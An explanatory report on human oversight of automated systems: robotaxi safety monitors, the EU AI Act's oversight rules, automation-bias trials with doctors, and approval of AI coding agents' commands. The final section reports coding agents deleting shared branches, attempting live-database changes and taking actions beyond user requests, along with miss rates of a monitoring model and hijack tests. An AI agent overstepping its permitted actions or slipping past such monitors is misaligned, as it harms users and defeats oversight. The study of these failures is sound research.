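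These safety drivers were clearly useful, but the researchers counted only the occasions when the drivers took over appropriately. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the errors the drivers missed. Safety drivers who intervene every 78 kilometres have more reason to stay alert than those in a car that almost never makes a mistake.

### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. The service had 14 crashes in its first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), which is based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Two caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

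Tesla's safety monitors were less able to intervene than Uber's operators. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reports that Tesla moved them from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, where a person cannot reach the brake pedal. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a monitor behind the wheel in two of the crashes, so the seating may have varied.

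EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares Tesla's crash rate with that of human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. This is unfair to Tesla, whose reports can include minor collisions that nobody would report to the police. But human drivers were still four times safer by Tesla's own measure, according to Fortune (2026).

While monitors were aboard, all these rates reflected the software and the monitor together. Electrek points out that nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. If they prevented many, the software was much worse than the crash rate suggests and removing them would be dangerous, but if they prevented almost none, they added little protection.

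Tesla began offering rides without monitors in January 2026, when its crash descriptions were still confidential. NHTSA later released descriptions of all 17 crashes up to that point, according to Samaa TV. Adding remote operators to the safeguard had created a new way for it to fail, and two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving with a monitor in the car. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped and would not move, so the monitor asked for help. The remote operator took over, accelerated, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence.

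The later record looks better but is hard to interpret. EVwire found no Tesla robotaxi crashes in the reports for June 2026, when Waymo filed 46 monthly reports for a far larger fleet of nearly 3,900 cars. Even at the earlier crash rate that EVXL reported, a fleet that drove 57,000 miles in a month would have a 37% chance of no crash.

### Tesla owners and the Autopilot recall

Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars, steers within a lane and controls speed while the owner watches the road. NHTSA investigated roughly 1,000 crashes that happened while it was in use. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security.

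Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The company had concluded that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), and it issued a software update intended to keep drivers engaged. This is better than relying on instructions alone, because owners have no training course or supervisor. The Macquarie researcher George Nasser told Downes that it was unrealistic to expect buyers to train for new features, and argued for better design. In 2025, by contrast, China's public security ministry issued guidelines calling for carmakers to train users.

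By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is high, but it does not measure whether drivers watched the road more carefully.

NHTSA doubted almost from the start that Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked, and in April 2024 it opened a formal inquiry, known as a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. NHTSA had also tested cars before and after the update with the driver-facing camera covered, and could not identify a difference in when the warnings began.

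The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence, because updated cars would still crash sometimes even if the remedy had halved the risk. The camera test is more informative, although it covers only one condition. If the new warnings started no sooner than the old ones with the camera covered, the update gave a driver who was looking away no earlier protection in that condition.

Auto Dealer Today reported that owners had to opt in to part of Tesla's recall remedy and could later reverse it, so that part depended on the people it was supposed to control. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made other, apparently related updates outside the recall. It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion.

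## Trained human oversight under the EU AI Act, and trials of whether it works

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act of 2024 has required organisations to prepare their staff to use AI. Stricter rules on the design and supervision of high-risk systems were due to follow in 2026 and 2027, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, people who apply for a job or a loan depend partly on staff noticing when the software is wrong. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave deliberately wrong AI advice to doctors trained to use AI, and the doctors' diagnoses became markedly less accurate.

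### What the Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. A bank that buys software to score loan applicants is a deployer. Most of the relevant rules cover only high-risk systems. These include software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

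| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks | Administrative |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Mixed |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack | Engineering |
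| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Administrative |

Article 14 has the most detail about the overseer. The system's design must let that person understand what the system can and cannot do and notice when it behaves oddly. Under the provisions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

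A stop button is a physical feature, but it works only if someone decides to press it. The Uber operator in Tempe had a brake pedal and knew how to use it, but that didn't prevent the crash. Awareness of automation bias is an even weaker protection, because someone can know about the bias and still miss it in a particular case.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The checks need to be separate because having a second person present does not guarantee that an error is caught. Two doctors were present when Wayne Jowett was given a fatal injection in Nottingham.

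Article 15 is the closest of the four to an engineering control, because a system that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for people to catch. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for instance with a backup.

Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not set a number of missed errors that would require suspension.

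### Why the high-risk rules are late

Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" need technical detail before an engineer can apply them. The EU expected harmonised standards to provide that detail. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies for the documents in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline and then a second one.

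| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The literacy duty and the first bans on certain AI practices begin to apply |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss their first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postpones them, enters into force |
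| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 begin to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin to apply to AI in regulated products |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes it to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures they need. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, similarly said when she announced the proposal that the point was to have the supporting documents in place first, not to back down from the rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European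 technology companies had lobbied for looser rules, so unfinished standards were probably not the only reason.

The standards were never compulsory, so a company could have complied without them, but it would have had to work out what was adequate and persuade the regulator. As with the nuclear plants' sumps, the lack of an agreed method is a fair reason for some delay, but the delay leaves people exposed to the hazard for longer.

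The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are better than the FAA's open-ended "interim action". But the original dates were fixed too, and legislators postponed the first of them six days before it was due.

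The postponement also does not settle how good human oversight has to be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thought it demanded too little could make the same complaint about the changes.

### How the training duty changed

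Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Commission proposed dropping this duty and making itself and the member states responsible for promoting literacy. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators kept a duty on organisations but reworded it, so that organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff.

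The wording is now about what the employer did rather than how much people knew. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform that welcomed the change, explains that employers need not guarantee each person a particular level of competence. The law firm Steptoe likewise reports that the law requires no specific level, and that the Commission will publish practical examples.

The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was especially burdensome for small ones. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus hardly needs the same training programme as a hospital that uses AI to read scans. But the Omnibus relaxed the duty for the hospital too, and the more specific rule on competent overseers won't apply there until 2027 or later.

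Regulators never had the chance to enforce the stricter wording, which had applied since February 2025. The Omnibus softened it six days before enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026.

### What protects people in the meantime

The EU has not described literacy training as a stopgap for the missing design rules, and several other protections already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned some practices, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026, organisations have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

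Older laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply. EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious consequences that a machine makes alone, which gives a bank or an employer a reason to add a human reviewer. But an organisation can add a reviewer for legal reasons and never find out whether the reviewer catches any mistakes.

Some high-risk systems may never come under the new rules. Legal 500 explains that a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities do not get this indefinite exemption. A recruitment tool that a company launches in November 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore stay outside Articles 14, 15 and 26. The postponement gave providers of stand-alone systems 16 more months to launch products that qualify for the exemption.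 The FAA made a similar allowance for newly built 737 MAX 8s with the old anti-ice system.

### What proof of training a regulator can demand

Under the revised Article 4, an organisation has to show that it took measures. Mondaq suggests training for particular roles, internal guidance and regular awareness activities. Under the Commission's guidance on the original article, organisations needed no certificate, and an internal record of training was enough. An inspector can therefore ask what an organisation did and for whom, and one with a sensible course and good attendance records has a strong answer even if nobody has checked whether its staff can spot a wrong recommendation.

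Once Article 26 applies, deployers of high-risk systems must choose overseers who are competent and have authority, so a regulator could reasonably ask how a deployer knows its overseers are competent. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they also record the final decisions, an inspector could calculate how often overseers rejected the system's advice.

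Articles 4, 14 and 26 do not expressly require a test of how many errors overseers catch. In a policy brief on the draft law, Walter (2023) objected that it gave no consideration to human error in supervising AI. That objection is slightly too strong for the final Act, which mentions automation bias. He also proposed using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case, but the EU did not adopt this requirement.

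### The trial of AI-trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 that was in effect a seeded test of trained overseers. They report it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 participants were registered doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. That is far more training than most employers are likely to offer under Article 4.

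Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern.

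Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. A second score covered only the diagnosis the participant thought most likely.

| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
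| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where the second group's score for the most likely diagnosis would have been about 37 points lower. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read a wrong answer was probably even larger.

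The trial is limited by its small size and fictitious cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover. The researchers also changed the scoring. The most likely diagnosis was worth up to two points when they first registered the trial in April 2025 (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025), but up to 18 in the later registration, which gives it much more influence over the main result. The change does not affect the second score, which fell by even more, because that score is a percentage of the available points in both versions.

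An error rate of one case in two is also much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Doctors who saw several bad answers in an hour might have become suspicious, whereas in normal use a long run of good answers could make them less careful.

### Why the trial cannot measure the effect of training

The researchers concluded that even doctors trained in AI are vulnerable to automation bias, and their results support this. The study can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

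The missing number is how far an untrained doctor's score would have fallen. The figures in the first column below are invented.

| Fall among untrained doctors | Fall among trained doctors (measured) | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 14 points | Halves the damage |
| 14 points | 14 points | None |
| 7 points | 14 points | Doubles the damage |

The last row is plausible, because a course that teaches doctors how to get good answers from a chatbot might well make them more inclined to trust it.

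A trial that could distinguish between these rows would have four groups. Researchers would randomly assign doctors first to get the training or not, and then to get the flawed advice or not. If scores varied about as much as they did in Lahore, a trial of 60 doctors would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of training that cut the fall in scores from 28 points to 14. Detecting a difference of seven points would take about 240 doctors.

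There seems to be no published trial of this kind from 2025 or 2026. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* was an earlier trial from the same course of research in Pakistan. In it, 58 doctors trained in using language models completed the study either with or without access to one. Those with access scored 71.4% on average, and the others 42.6%. The abstract concludes that AI education is critically needed. But both groups had been trained, so the trial measures the benefit of access to the model, and untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

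*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* is the closest to a comparison of trained and untrained users. It surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital centre who worked with such a system. Nurses with prior training were more likely to follow the correct procedure, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the data to make the groups more comparable. The link also shrank when they adjusted for how much the nurses knew about the relevant law, although that adjustment could hide a real benefit if training works by increasing knowledge. Following the procedure also doesn't show that a nurse would catch a wrong alert.

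### Experience, explanations and better displays

Professional experience gives some protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
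|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were good, so an employer who looked only at ordinary results could not have known how differently they handled bad ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. A company cannot supply years of practice in a short literacy course.

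Explaining the system does not reliably help either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The result is discouraging for literacy training, which is largely explanation and practice.

Supporting evidence can make people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the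 right answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

Whether citations help overall depends on how often the model is right. A supporting citation is associated with 43 more corrections per 100 cases in which only the model is right, and 57 more mistakes per 100 in which only the doctor is right. On those figures, citations improve the overall result if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where only one of them is right, though patients whose doctors were right at first could still be worse off. This threshold is a rough guide, because answers with convincing citations may differ from the others in ways that also affect how doctors respond.

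Changing when people see the advice looks more promising than explanation alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could have its software hide the suggestion until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. This is close to an engineering control because it does not depend on the doctor remembering to think first, although the doctor can still defer to the model afterwards.

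The other is a warning about the particular case. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The design was partly similar to the Lahore trial's, but the researchers varied the display and kept the errors the same for everyone. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, that group saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. It scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

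All 72 had been trained, so the gain was in addition to any effect of the training. A provider could build such a warning into a product under Article 14. The warning would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong answer might do more harm than no light.

### The Commission's experiment on biased recommendations

Doctors in these trials could have checked each diagnosis against the facts of the case, but discrimination is harder to see. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination.

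Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some got recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory system from producing discriminatory decisions. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

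These overseers rejected the advice 45% of the time, but they rejected fair advice as often as biased advice, so their rejections did not filter out the bias. An inspector who saw only the 45% figure in a company's logs might mistake it for vigorous oversight. The override rate is weak evidence of good oversight unless someone knows which recommendations should have been overridden. A seeded test therefore has to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

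The failure also has a different cause from the one in Lahore. A recruiter who sees the AI recommend one applicant over another cannot tell from that single case whether it would have recommended the other if their sexes had been reversed. The bias shows up only across many decisions, so more time or attention would not help the recruiter detect it. An analyst could find it before anyone used the system by comparing its recommendations for hundreds of similar men and women.

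In interviews, participants also said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. A literacy course might teach a loan officer what algorithmic bias is, but not what to do when a fair decision looks worse for the bank. The experiment did not compare trained with untrained overseers, so it does not show how much such guidance would help.

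### Does requiring oversight make flawed systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make doubtful systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. When the system goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who had little chance of preventing it.

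If Green is right, bad oversight is worse than none, because the agency might not have bought the system without the promise of oversight. Before an institution adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The counterargument is that human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's article, though quite critical, cites child welfare workers who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, drivers who took over from automated cars in time, and the many users who have spotted false statements by ChatGPT. On this view, overseers need enough time, the right information and real authority, which Articles 14 and 26 are meant to give them.

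The trials only partly support this reply. The doctors in Lahore had about 12 minutes per case and were completely free to ignore the AI, but its errors still misled them. The recruiters and bankers used their authority often, but to no effect. The reply looks strongest on information, as the traffic-light trial suggests, but that part also depends most on design and least on training.

Green's remedy also has a drawback, because a hospital that withheld a language model until it had proved its oversight would forgo the model's benefits in the meantime. In the earlier Pakistani trial, access to a model raised doctors' scores by nearly 30 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so their supervision did not improve on its score in those cases. The trial used written cases and does not justify removing the doctor, but its results make it hard to argue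 that waiting is always safer.

The two sides disagree more about when to start using a system than about what evidence is needed. Green wants proof before an agency adopts the system. Someone who trusts oversight more might let a hospital start using a tool on cases where a second test would catch a mistake, while measuring how its doctors respond to both good and bad advice. Either approach would require the hospital to find out how often its trained staff are misled, which it could do by giving them a few dozen prepared cases in an afternoon.

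## People approving the actions of AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and take actions on a computer. If a developer asks it to fix a bug in a website, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to test the change, and tries again if a test fails. Some commands do damage that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or altering a database that customers are using. An agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas bad medical advice from ChatGPT doesn't harm a patient until a doctor acts on it.

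Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, originally set its agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these settings "purposefully conservative". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's agents had deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and had tried to change a live database.

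The user's approval was the credited operator action. The approval prompts served as a temporary measure while Anthropic built an automated check, though the company did not call them one. They relied on users' existing knowledge, on the assumption that someone who writes software should recognise a dangerous command. Most users had no formal training in reviewing an agent's actions, and their numbers grew quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026.

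Users could already run the agent in a sandbox, an engineering control that isolates it so that it cannot damage anything outside. Anthropic considered this safe but laborious, because users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability and many tasks need network access.

A coding agent waits for an answer, so a developer, unlike a 737 MAX crew, has no deadline for approving each action. The difficulty is the number of approvals, which Anthropic estimates at dozens or hundreds a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 approvals would take an hour and 40 minutes and use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

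### A seeded test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the kind of test that the FAA and Uber could have run on their operators. The researchers hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

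The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
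| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone would have stopped, but 76 points more than the person alone.

The two safeguards would have done slightly better together if their misses had been unrelated. People would then have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, instead of six. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that were hard for the software to catch were probably hard for people too, so a human reviewer is a weaker backup than the 13.6% figure would imply.

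People also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear, so some of the decline could reflect differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions. But the decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering too many. Safety drivers also became less attentive during long drives, but they had almost nothing to do, whereas these testers had to keep answering prompts.

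### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at 93%. The company thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone cannot establish it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. This figure is invented, and so are the two reviewers in the table.

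| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every command and also turns down some unwanted ones | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and rejects 3% at random | Usually 0 of 5 | About 30 of 995 | 97% |

A company could not tell these reviewers apart from the approval rate alone, but it could by seeding a few commands. It could also mistake frequent rejections for good oversight, as with the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment.

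Users reject plans much more often. When Claude describes what it intends to do before starting a task, they turn down 39% of its plans. They may be reading the plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one can be a way of asking for changes. The review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers another reason. It finds that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give people the most information, while the typical prompt, a single line of raw command text, gives them the least.

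Many users no longer see the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These figures are stronger evidence than the 97% that the safeguard is failing, because users can't catch a dangerous command if they are never asked to approve it.

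However, users may not want this much automation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a person may keep clicking "yes" out of fatigue. An agent that offers to stop asking after several approvals may therefore get permanent permission because the user was temporarily tired.

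### How far to trust Anthropic's study

Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It says business-plan customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it wants to sell models that can work unattended for hours. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands used in the study, which may have been the kind its check handles well.

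The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably pay more attention. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them. They would need to catch six and a half times as many to match the check.

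No group in the study received training, so, as with the trial of doctors in Lahore, we cannot tell how much a course would have helped. Anthropic could have given half the testers a short lesson with examples of dangerous commands, then compared the two groups. With about 500 people in each group, the comparison would very probably have detected an improvement from 13.6% to 25%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the seeded test because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so the auto-mode figure could be lower because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in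 that mode.

### Independent studies

Researchers outside the AI companies have found the same general weakness, but their estimates of its size vary widely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

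That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the task was much easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and people made only 18 decisions, which took them a little over two minutes in total. Whether to allow some of the actions was also a matter of taste. For example, most people let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which poses little danger.

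A second group saw fewer prompts because a language model screened the actions first. The model flagged all seven excessive actions for the user to review, along with three that the task required. People blocked only 53.9% of the seven, so screening did not make them noticeably more careful. If the software had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three legitimate actions. An automated check that asks a person to decide is therefore still partly an administrative control.

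In a third group, people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve each action, mostly because people in this group said yes when the assistant asked.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily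 be chance.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve actions more carelessly, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that a course that mainly tells people about the risks may not make them more careful, but does not prove it, because the developers described their own habits and were not a representative sample.

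*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information (a few reports fall into both groups). The reports indicate that switched-off prompts were a bigger problem than uninformative ones, but we cannot calculate a failure rate from them because they leave out the times when a user read the prompt and prevented the damage.

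Other experiments have tested the conditions in which people oversee agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people complete some web tasks themselves and watch an agent do others, without telling them that the study was about manipulative website designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers, who used four versions of an approval screen. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare trained and untrained people on approving a coding agent's commands.

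### From user approval to an automated check

Anthropic offered auto mode as an optional preview earlier in 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. It planned to switch large organisations over within about a month, but on 22 October it was still promising to email their administrators before the change.

In Claude Code's auto mode, some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, run without review. A separate language model checks the rest before they run. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

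This is an engineering control because it works even if the user is not paying attention, but it is less dependable than a valve that closes by itself. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of those misses resulted from a choice to block fewer harmless actions. A fast first stage missed only 6.6% but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

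Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic improve the check by testing it on simulated attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with auto mode on. None succeeded, but this provides little evidence about the check itself, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

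### Whether people should still review high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. It described the early version of auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

This advice can still be right, even though the company giving it has just reported that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. The study measured people clicking through ordinary prompts, which is a different task from spending half an hour examining one database change. If a reviewer doing the slower task caught half of the 116 commands that the check allowed, detection would rise from 89% to 94.5%, which would be well worth the time when a mistake could shut down a business.

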